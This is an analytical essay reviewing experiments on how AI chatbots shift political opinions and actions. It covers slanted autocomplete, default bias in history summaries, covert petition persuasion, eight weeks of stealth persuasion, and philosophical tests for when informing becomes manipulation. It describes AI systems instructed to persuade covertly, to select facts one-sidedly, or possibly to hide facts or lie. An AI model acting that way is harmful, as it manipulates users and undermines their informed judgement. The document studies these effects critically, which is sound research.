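The order in which people hear arguments matters too. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), gave people competing messages on a policy, either together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together largely cancelled out. When they arrived apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message kept the opinion it had given them.

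Ideal updating would not produce either pattern. Return to the woman with the weak prior, who moved from 50 to 65 after hearing evidence that pointed to 80. If she then hears equally good evidence pointing to 20, her new position is

(2 × 65 + 20) ÷ 3 = 50

because her opinion of 65 now combines two equally good sources, her prior and the first message. She ends at 50 whichever side speaks first. If order changes where people end up, then something besides the content of the messages is affecting them.

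In the psychedelics experiment, Lin and colleagues' published regression implies that someone who started at 50 ended at about 62 after hearing the case for the measure, and at about 39 after hearing the case against. Because the researchers chose the AI's side at random, both groups would have had the same average opinion if they had learned all the relevant facts and arguments. They moved in opposite directions, so at least one group must have moved away from that informed opinion, even if every fact the AI mentioned was true.

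Lasting change is somewhat better evidence of learning than an immediate shift, since a thought that is merely fresh in someone's mind should soon give way to others. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and found that about a third of the effect remained. People who could recall something about the conversation retained slightly more of the effect, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some participants had evidently kept the opinion and forgotten the reasons. That can happen after real learning, as it does with most of what people learn at school, but they could no longer check whether the reasons were any good.

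In a presidential race, the other side usually answers within hours, and voters hear both cases many times before they vote. On a water bond, there may be no organised opposition and hardly any news coverage. A voter whose support for the bond rises from 50 to 65 after talking to a chatbot would return to 50 if someone made an equally good case against it, but she may never hear one.

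## Does an AI that only answers questions also change opinions?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told the AI which side to take. The chatbots people ask about politics in ordinary life usually have no such instructions. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. Almost a third of chatbot users had asked one about politics or current affairs in the weeks before the vote, which would be up to 13% of eligible voters. If plain answers also change opinions, chatbots will still influence people without being instructed to persuade.

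### Two little-known protests

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events. One summary covered February 1919, when about 65,000 workers in Seattle stopped work for five days in the first general strike in the United States. The other covered the protests of 1968, when student groups calling themselves the Third World Liberation Front demanded university courses on the history and culture of students of colour. Those protests led to the first ethnic studies departments. The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice.

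Each person read one of four versions, chosen at random. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of survey answers typical of a liberal or a conservative. All the versions were factually accurate, and the researchers never instructed the model to change anyone's mind.

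| Version | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 |

The default summaries therefore left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, with about half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries. The difference of 0.10 is 0.14 standard deviations, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average persuasive conversation had nearly four times that effect. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the sociologist Daniel Karell, who led the research, calls the effects modest but suggests they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment involved a single sitting, so it didn't test this.

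The evidence for the default effect is also fairly weak. With about 480 readers per version, the margin of error is roughly 0.09, nearly as large as the effect. Shu and colleagues found no clear default effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they looked at each group separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. Since an overall effect must come from at least one group, either the effect is small and spread out or the overall result is partly luck. The evidence for the liberal version's effect is stronger, since it moved all three groups by about 0.2. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may lean more, less or the other way.

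Familiarity with the events may matter, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers chose events that few people know about. Karell says in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that they would probably have found no effect had they used the attacks of September 11, because people already have firm opinions about them. This guess fits the evidence that weakly held opinions are easier to change.

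### What a comparison with Wikipedia can show

The 0.10 is a difference between the effects of two texts:

measured difference = shift caused by the AI summary − shift caused by the Wikipedia summary

Every participant read one of the four versions, with no comparison group that read nothing. The result would be the same if the AI summary made readers 0.10 more liberal and Wikipedia had no effect, or if Wikipedia made them 0.10 more conservative and the AI summary had no effect. It would also be the same if both texts made readers more liberal, the AI summary by 0.30 and Wikipedia by 0.20. So the experiment shows that two accurate accounts of the same events can leave people with different opinions, but it doesn't show which account is slanted.

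In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same summaries, the researchers write that no source can be unbiased and that they chose Wikipedia because people would otherwise read it. That makes Wikipedia a sensible comparison for studying what changes when people switch to a chatbot. To find out whether either source misleads people, we would need to know what those people would think if they were well informed. A benchmark called DeliberationBench tries to provide that kind of baseline.

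Other research suggests that Wikipedia does lean somewhat. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate articles about 1,394 government members from around the world. The models rated 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased, compared with 39% of those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok. Wikipedia tended to favour socially liberal politicians. If its history articles lean the same way, the 0.10 understates how far GPT-4o's default summaries were from neutral. However, the models disagreed widely about what counts as neutral. DeepSeek rated 87% of all the articles neutral, and Claude rated 25% neutral.

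Neutrality is hard to judge even when every statement is accurate. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compare how Wikipedia and Grokipedia report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law in April 2019 banning abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports only the signing. Grokipedia also calls DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that a heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks. A classifier for political text put the chance that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 100% for Grokipedia's. Both sentences are accurate, and Grokipedia's is more informative. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone who has taken one.

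In the companion paper, Karell and colleagues also tested how much readers had learned, apparently using the same participants. People who read the default AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia, by 0.48 standard deviations. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may be why. Readers of both slanted versions also learned more than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than anyone. Greater learning alone may therefore not explain why the AI changed opinions.

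The liberal and conservative summaries taught the tested facts about equally well, but readers' opinions ended up 0.31 apart. Every version contained the answers to all the questions, so those facts can't explain the gap. It must come from wording, emphasis or facts that the questions didn't cover. For the information account, this means that a test can show that people learned something, but not whether what they learned changed their opinions.

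### Does giving a reason count as persuasion?

Chatbots give reasons and numbers all the time, even when nobody has asked them to argue for anything. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) named this behavior after the paper's title and measured how common it is in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into opening questions about politics, mental health, marketing and general knowledge, such as why so many more people now react badly to gluten. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. They simulated 6,000 conversations, half with an instruction to persuade and half without.

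Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each chatbot reply and named up to three persuasive techniques from a list of 40. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies written without the instruction to persuade, but in only 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. About 69% of the chatbot replies contained a technique listed as a logical appeal, compared with 23% of the Reddit comments. Reddit users more often appealed to negative emotions or cited personal experience.

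A technique that turns up in 99.96% of replies is probably just part of answering a question. The instructions to Gemini gave three worked examples, all containing persuasive techniques. One explained that nicotine patches reduce cravings by delivering a lower dose without the other chemicals in cigarettes, and was labelled "Logical Appeal". Another gave the annual number of deaths from smoking, which counted as evidence-based persuasion. Only 58% of Gemini's labels for a sample of chatbot replies matched those of human experts. The chatbots also tended to write long replies, which may have given them more chances to use a technique. The users were simulated, so they had no opinions to change. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't make the message persuasive.

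By this standard, a pharmacist who explains how a patch works is persuading the customer. A definition that covers nearly every helpful answer does little to help us decide which answers should worry us. But giving reasons and numbers isn't always harmless. If the water-district voter asks how much water the old pipes lose, "a fifth" answers her question, but if she asks how she should vote and the chatbot mentions only the leaks, the same figure is an argument for voting yes. A more useful test is whether the chatbot would have mentioned an equally relevant figure for the other side just as readily.

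In simulated conversations, telling the models to persuade increased the share of replies with logical appeals only from 69% to 77%. Framing, or presenting something in a particular light, rose from 34% to 52%. Attempts to get users to reflect, such as asking why they want to quit smoking now, fell from about 21% to under 4%. Ordinary answers thus give reasons nearly as often as persuasive ones, so it is hard for users to tell the two apart by how well argued they are, and they might learn more from noticing whether the chatbot ever asks what they think.

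### Chatbots and search engines

Ordinary answers can still leave people better informed. Besides their survey, Luettgau and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,147 British adults researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics. One true statement was that Britain's ten warmest years on record had all come since 2002, and one false statement was that its prison population had tripled in ten years.

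Research increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones, and chatbots worked about as well as search engines. People with a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those using search. In the researchers' statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided beforehand that differences smaller than 0.05 wouldn't matter. The experiment found no clear difference, but because the interval extends beyond 0.05 in both directions, it didn't establish that the two methods are equally good. Chatbots could be about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective.

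The knowledge test also had some flaws. One statement marked as true was that England and Wales imprison a larger share of their people than anywhere else in Europe, but Poland and Turkey both imprison a larger share.

Luettgau and colleagues also measured political opinions, such as whether Britain should make it easier to claim asylum. Looking into a topic moved people towards progressive opinions and away from conservative ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. So opinions can shift when people just look things up, even without AI. The experiment can't show whether the shift brought people closer to their informed opinion or reflected a slant in what both chatbots and websites tend to provide.

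In follow-up experiments with 1,711 people, the researchers used two prompts to slant GPT-4o's answers. One told it to flatter users and agree with them. The other told it to argue for one of two opposed sets of opinions, chosen at random, using only accurate information. Neither prompt detectably changed how much people learned. That is plausible even if the slanted model was good at persuading, because people can still learn from accurate information that supports only one side.

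The researchers also conclude that the slanted prompts didn't change people's views any more than the ordinary model did, but this doesn't follow for opinions. If the slanted models moved half of their users 10 points in a progressive direction and the other half 10 points in a conservative direction, the average change would be zero. The analysis they describe compares slanted models with ordinary ones but doesn't account for which side the model was on, so it could easily miss such an effect. Other experiments that tracked the model's side found large effects. One was the 2025 study led by Hackenburg, who was also a lead author on this paper.

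### Finishing other people's sentences

AI can also influence people who never ask it a question. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues. Some saw suggested continuations from an AI that the researchers had set to favour one side, and could accept them with a single key. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which someone typed "In my view" and the AI suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

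In the first experiment, which was about standardised tests in education, people who saw suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point more favourable on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. This is more than four times the effect of the default history summaries, which weren't meant to favour a side. Opinions also shifted among the people who saw suggestions but never accepted one, about 30% of that group. In the second experiment, the researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, and people with suggestions again moved towards the view in the suggestions, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

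These suggestions supplied only a little information, since a phrase about the constitution is an argument. In the first experiment, another group read the arguments as a list before writing, to test whether the arguments alone were responsible for the influence. The list had a weaker effect, so part of the influence seems to come from writing alongside the AI. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or work out what they think from it. Or the suggestions may keep one side's arguments in mind. The list might also have been less effective because people skimmed it once, whereas the suggestions kept appearing.

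About three-quarters of the people who saw the slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Telling people that the AI was biased, either before or afterwards, didn't reduce the effect. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, by contrast, a general warning roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. Perhaps people can discount a chatbot's facts once they suspect it of choosing them selectively, but find it harder to discount a thought that now seems to be their own.

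These experiments show that an AI can have a sizeable influence on opinions without holding a conversation or supplying many facts. The view that AI persuades mainly by supplying accurate information doesn't explain this influence. The researchers slanted the auto-complete suggestions deliberately, however, so the experiments don't show that ordinary auto-complete changes opinions.

### Every short answer selects

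Even a chatbot that nobody has slanted selects which information to include. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, studied AI summaries of 13,777 American news articles in three web browsers. On average, the articles contradicted only 2.5% of the sentences in a summary. But nearly a third of ideologically slanted articles got a more neutral summary, and more than half of angry articles got a calmer one.

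AI can therefore be less slanted than the human writing it replaces, but it toned down the articles unevenly. It gave a more neutral summary of 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans, compared with 23% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from how journalists express praise and criticism, not from a preference in the AI. Either way, someone who reads only the summary gets a different impression of the party from someone who reads the article, even if nobody intended it.

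The water-district voter's example shows why this can't be avoided. Suppose again that there are ten equally strong facts about whether new pipes would pay for themselves, six in favour and four against, which together support a probability of 69%. This time she asks a neutral question, and the chatbot has room for four facts, which it could choose in 210 ways. The table shows what would happen if it chose at random and she took the answer at face value.

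| Facts in the answer | Share of random answers | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four in favour | 7% | 84% |
| Three in favour, one against | 38% | 69% |
| Two on each side | 43% | 50% |
| One in favour, three against | 11% | 31% |
| Four against | 0.5% | 16% |

Most random answers would leave her somewhere other than 69%, even though every answer is true and none is chosen with an aim. Giving two facts on each side would always leave her at 50%, as if the evidence were evenly divided, even though that rule seems fair. To get her to 69%, the chatbot would have to give three facts in favour and one against, which she might well take for bias. To choose that mix, it would need a good idea of what all ten facts show together, and people disagree about that on most political questions.

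Real models don't choose facts at random either. If one did, and answered a thousand voters, some would end up too favourable to the pipes and others not favourable enough. A model that habitually mentions costs before benefits would push all thousand the same way, and its developer might never have noticed the habit. Whether this counts as persuasion depends partly on whether persuasion requires intent, but the effect on the vote would be the same either way. The voter could ask for the other six facts, but a clear, accurate answer to her question gives her little reason to suspect they exist.

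## What does information fail to explain?

Most of the experiments described so far end with people rating their opinions or beliefs. Campaigns and charities usually also want people to vote, sign petitions or give money, and they want any change of mind to last at least until polling day. Facts seem to explain much of the change in ratings, but less of what people then do.

### Signing a real petition

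*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and their colleagues, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants discussed a real petition with an AI, on a cause such as proportional representation, facial recognition or the suffering of mother pigs. The researchers instructed the AI to get them to sign without revealing that aim, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards everyone could sign a petition by entering their name and email address on its page and agreeing to receive the organisation's emails.

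The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4.

Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions more than other approaches did, but it was no better at getting people to sign the petition. In the first experiment, an AI told to supply those facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Signing rose by 12 points with the facts prompt and 13 points with the random prompts. The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each group.

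| Strategy | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies had effects of between 16.2 and 20.6 points. They were stirring empathy and outrage, describing participants as people who act on their values, having them imagine regretting not signing, and giving facts about what individual actions achieve. Issue facts were therefore the least effective way to get signatures, although they were the most effective way to change attitudes. They still had more than two-thirds of the best strategy's effect on signatures.

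After the conversation, participants rated how much they had learned on a scale from 0 to 100. Support for the petition changed more in conditions where people felt they had learned more. The correlation was 0.87 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.85 across the eight strategies in the second. The correlations between these ratings and signing the petition were −0.15 and −0.16.

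A correlation of −0.16 across eight strategies is very imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0.6, so a fairly strong positive link is still possible. The direct comparison between strategies is better evidence because the researchers assigned the strategies at random and, for the second experiment, planned the comparison in advance.

The size of the effects also suggests that most people did not sign because they had come to like the petition more. Average support rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. Suppose that support follows a bell curve, that everyone's support rises by the same amount, and that people sign once their support passes some cutoff. The share who cross the cutoff is then at most

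0.15 × 0.40 = 6%

where 0.40 is the height of the bell curve at its peak. Signing rose by more than three times that. The real pattern could be less tidy, for instance if the people nearest the cutoff moved most, but greater support is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Part of the remaining effect may come from simply being asked to sign. Every persuasive AI tried to get a signature and kept people on the subject for several minutes, while the control group talked about recycling. No version of the AI discussed the petition neutrally or just asked people to sign, so we can't tell how much any argument added to the effect of the request. Being asked might also explain why eight such different strategies had such similar effects.

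### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political campaigns distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, from mobilisation, getting people who already agree to act. Suppose one voter opposes a water bond, while her neighbour supports it but hasn't posted his ballot. Facts about leaking pipes might change her mind, but he already knows about the leaks and needs a reminder, or a plan to post the ballot on his way to work.

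The petition experiments fit this distinction. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among people who had. Supporters had less room to raise their ratings, but a further check indicated that this did not explain the pattern.

A strategy can change people's support without changing whether they sign, or the reverse, if the two effects occur in different people. Suppose a petition has 50 supporters and 50 opponents, and an AI's facts raise each opponent's support by one point on a seven-point scale. Average support across the 100 people rises by half a point, but the petition gains no signatures if opponents who moved from 2 to 3 still don't sign. Suppose another AI gets ten of the supporters to sign by helping them plan how to do it. Signing rises by 10 percentage points, and average support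 doesn't change.

This limits the information account more than it contradicts it. The account is about opinions, and it implies that facts should have little effect on people who already know them or already agree. But it leaves out a large influence on behaviour. A campaign that chose among the eight strategies by measuring only attitudes would pick issue facts, and would collect fewer signatures than with any other strategy.

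### Facts about what a donation achieves

Facts about what an action would achieve may matter more when people decide whether to act. Someone can be convinced that child poverty is a serious problem and still doubt that donating a pound would make any difference. In the weighted-sum formula for attitudes, each belief is about what a policy would do, but a decision to donate also depends on beliefs about what the donation would do. A chatbot can supply facts about that too.

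Hackenburg and colleagues used this approach in the last of their experiments comparing AI with skilled humans. The AI had already changed more opinions than debaters and canvassers had. For this experiment, they recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of these canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to share concrete facts about how individual donations lead to measurable results.

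People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 21 pence, than a control group that had discussed something non-political. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give something, and those who gave were more generous.

The experiment can't establish that information can drive behaviour when it is about the action and not just the issue, because every AI conversation used the same strategy. An AI that told a moving story, or asked people to commit to an amount, might have raised just as much. Comparing the AI with the canvassers doesn't settle the question either, since they differed in far more than their use of facts.

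Participants' ratings of their conversation partners don't settle the question either. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers by 10.3 points out of 100 for giving information about impact, but by 12.6 for drawing them into commitments and by 15.0 for helping them plan how to act. The AI may have used those methods without being told to, or people who had just given money may have rated everything about their partner more highly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the second possibility, which is consistent with the AI scoring higher on all 14 questions.

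In the petition experiments, facts about impact got no more signatures than plans or pledges. The two projects' donation results aren't directly comparable. The AIs in the first petition experiment raised giving by only 4.9 points, but they were older models raising money for eight different organisations, and they were instructed to get a signature.

### How long do the effects last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from their experiments with debaters and canvassers to answer the same questions again. The 2,782 people who re-rated their political attitudes did so after a median of ten months. In the conversations the researchers could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. People from the charity experiment got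 a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up.

Other experiments measured how much remained after a few weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) included one as a side test, in which people discussed social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced.

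| Opinion or decision | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| British policy issues (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| US presidential candidates | Over a month | About a third |
| British policy issues (2026 experiments) | Median of 10 months | 14% |
| A new donation to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

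These figures don't fit a steady decline. To fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months at a constant rate, the effect would have to keep about 83% of its size each month. But Hackenburg and colleagues had found in 2025 that only around 40% was left after one month, and at that rate almost nothing would remain after ten. The numbers would fit if about a seventh of the effect lasted and the rest faded by 70% a month. This is only a rough picture, because the experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that the effect shrinks quickly at first and a small part of it lasts.

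Such fading may or may not count against the information account, depending on what people remember. Suppose the water voter decides to vote yes after hearing the six facts, then forgets all of them within six months. If she stored her conclusion, she will still say yes. If she works out her opinion afresh whenever someone asks, as Zaller and Feldman proposed, only her dislike of public debt will come to mind and she will go back to no. The facts changed her opinion in both cases, so the account is compatible with both lasting and temporary effects.

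It would be more awkward if she still remembered and believed all six facts and had heard nothing new, but had changed her answer back to no anyway. Something other than the facts must then have changed her mind in the first place. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up can't detect this, because it measured people's attitudes but not what they remembered. It also can't distinguish forgetting from hearing counterarguments, and people could have heard plenty of those in ten months.

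The small lasting effect helps rule out the possibility that people were only trying to please the researchers or clicking carelessly, because they would then have had little reason to give similar answers months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. If the AI had simply overwhelmed people with long, rapid messages, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. This didn't visibly happen, but the remaining human effect was too small to measure well, so the comparison is weak.

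### Why conspiracy beliefs seem to change for longer

AI persuasion seems to have a longer-lasting effect on conspiracy beliefs than on political attitudes. In the 2024 experiments in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against people's chosen theories, the fall in belief "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", as quoted by Nieman Lab. Most of the effect on political attitudes had disappeared over a similar period.

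That result has since needed correction. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. In their revised abstract, they say the effect "remained 2 months later" but no longer call it "undiminished". Their main conclusions did not change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The immediate effect is therefore not in much doubt, but the evidence that it lasts comes mainly from the follow-up to the first of the original experiments.

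If the difference in durability is real, it could have several causes. Someone who has decided that a theory about an assassination is false need only remember that verdict, but an opinion about a policy depends on costs, benefits and values, and which of these come to mind most varies from day to day. The AI also addressed each believer's own reasons, which may have led people to think harder about its evidence. Supporters of a policy also often hear new arguments against it, whereas someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may rarely hear another argument for it.

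The difference between beliefs and attitudes can't be the whole explanation. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect faded within two weeks. Reminders made the effect last longer, which suggests that the correction had become harder to recall, not that people had found good reasons to reject it. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was no smaller after two weeks, although only about 50 people took part.

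### Can repetition make up for fading?

A chatbot that people use every day could renew its influence before it fades. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 registered American voters, who used a specially built chatbot as their everyday assistant. For eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

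Eight weeks of occasional arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one persuasive conversation. The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to argue during the eight weeks. Four in ten participants never had a conversation that mentioned universal basic income (UBI), and those whose chatbot argued in favour of it averaged only three such conversations.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for the people whom the chatbot never reached raises the estimated effect to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges, but they were no more persuaded. If facts persuaded by accumulating, these people should have changed their views more. However, the passages naming UBI had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one, so each may have contained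 too little information to matter.

Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. The estimated effect was 0.099 among people who'd had an opening for UBI in the day before that survey, and 0.059 among those who'd had one in the week before. Velez and colleagues did not plan this analysis, and people who talked about the economy that day may differ from others, but the pattern fits other experiments, where effects faded quickly at first. For most participants, the arguments were too infrequent and too brief to build on one another.

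### What people mean when they say they learned something

Some of the best evidence that information changes attitudes comes from people's own reports of learning. If these reports reflected only general satisfaction with a persuasive partner, we might expect them to be higher wherever the AI got more signatures, but in the petition experiments they weren't. This suggests, though only weakly because there were so few conditions, that saying "I learned a lot" is more closely connected with changing one's mind than with going along with a request.

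That connection could still run in either direction. Participants rated their learning after the conversation, when many had already changed their opinions. Someone who notices that she now supports proportional representation may conclude that she learned something. Costello and colleagues asked people whose conspiracy beliefs had weakened what they found persuasive, and those whose beliefs had weakened more were more likely to mention factual arguments. People may cite facts because facts persuaded them, or because evidence is a more respectable reason for changing one's mind than a friendly tone.

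Feeling informed also doesn't show that people have gained knowledge they can use later. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people took part in sessions over four weeks, judging the truth of information before, during and after getting help from a chatbot. The chatbot consistently corrected their mistakes while they were using it. But when they judged new items without it later in each session, their accuracy declined from week to week.

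Self-reports also can't show that what people learned was true, since people in the experiments with debaters and canvassers felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims too. When Costello and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories, participants even rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative than the one that debunked them, and came away trusting AI more.

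## When does informing become persuading?

An AI can mislead people and still leave them feeling well informed, so we need a test that doesn't rely on how a conversation felt. This is difficult partly because people use "persuading" for two different complaints. One is that a chatbot claimed to inform someone while it was really trying to win her over. The other is that it won her over by unfair means.

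These complaints concern two distinctions. The first is between informing, as a librarian does, and persuading, as a campaigner does, and both can be honest work. The second is between legitimate persuasion and manipulation, which is the difference between an honest campaigner and a dishonest one. A chatbot that openly argues for the water measure, using true and relevant facts, is persuading the voter without manipulating her. Arguments about AI often merge the two distinctions. People may assume that chatbots manipulate because they persuade, or that they only inform because they rely on facts.

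Persuasion can also be objectionable without being manipulative. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argues that offering good reasons can be disrespectful if the speaker doubts that the listener can find or weigh them herself, and steps in before she has had the chance. Suppose the voter asks a chatbot only for the date of the ballot, and it also explains why she should support new pipes. Everything it adds may be true and relevant, but she hadn't asked for help with that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a similar example, in which someone keeps giving rational arguments to a person who has made clear she doesn't want them. That is too much influence, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation.

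### Wanting to change someone's mind

Rogiers and colleagues include intent in their definition of persuasion. The best argument for this is that intent affects what a speaker says next. If the voter says she has heard enough about leaks, a speaker who wants to inform her will answer her other questions, while a speaker who wants a yes vote will look for another reason to vote yes. So two conversations that start with the same six facts can end very differently.

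However, teachers often want to change people's minds too. When a geography teacher shows the evidence to a pupil who thinks the earth is flat, she hopes he will change his mind, and she is surely informing him. The intent to change someone's mind may be a good sign of persuasion, but it doesn't rule out informing. Socrates made roughly this point to Gorgias.

Intent is a poorer guide to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them even though she never consciously set out to. The same problem arises with a program that tries many versions of a message and keeps whichever wins a candidate the most votes. It may settle on a trick that no person chose but that we would call manipulative if someone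 had.

Some philosophers would say that manipulation needs no intent, and others that software without intent can manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people real reasons. That definition suits AI well because we can investigate whether a developer took this care. A company that trains a model to score highly on persuasion, and never checks how the model persuades, is negligent in this sense, whatever it intended.

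Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains what would go wrong if a company tried to avoid the problem by building an AI that never changes anyone's mind. Developers could measure how conversations shift people's voting intentions and train the model until the average shift was zero. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this training would penalise good and bad reasons alike. The model might then hide important facts from voters, or even lie to them, to keep their opinions the same.

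### False statements

A simpler rule would be that influence becomes illegitimate when it relies on falsehoods. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has criticised it as a way of creating false beliefs. A false belief makes it harder for someone to get what she wants, even if she reasons well and nobody pressures her. If the voter wants the cheapest way to fix the pipes and a chatbot invents the price, she may choose the most expensive way. A rule against falsehood is also practical, because falsehoods are easier to check for than most other faults.

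Yet a librarian who reads from last year's leaflet says false things without persuading or manipulating anyone. Banning falsehoods also wouldn't prevent paltering, which misleads people with true statements. And some manipulators don't deceive at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative but needn't create any false belief. A chatbot that kept asking the voter whether she really wanted to let her neighbours down could be pressuring her without saying anything untrue.

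### One-sided selection

Stray suggests that persuasion is unacceptable if a chatbot leaves out key information or perspectives. This rule is appealing because voters usually want to know what the evidence shows overall, and a list of true sentences may not tell them. The six favourable facts about the pipes were all true, but on their own they made the case look much stronger than it was.

But a defence lawyer also presents only one side, and we don't normally say she manipulates the jury. The jurors know her job, and they hear from the prosecution too. Presenting only one side is a reasonable sign that someone is persuading, but whether it is also manipulative depends on what the listener knows and who else they will hear from.

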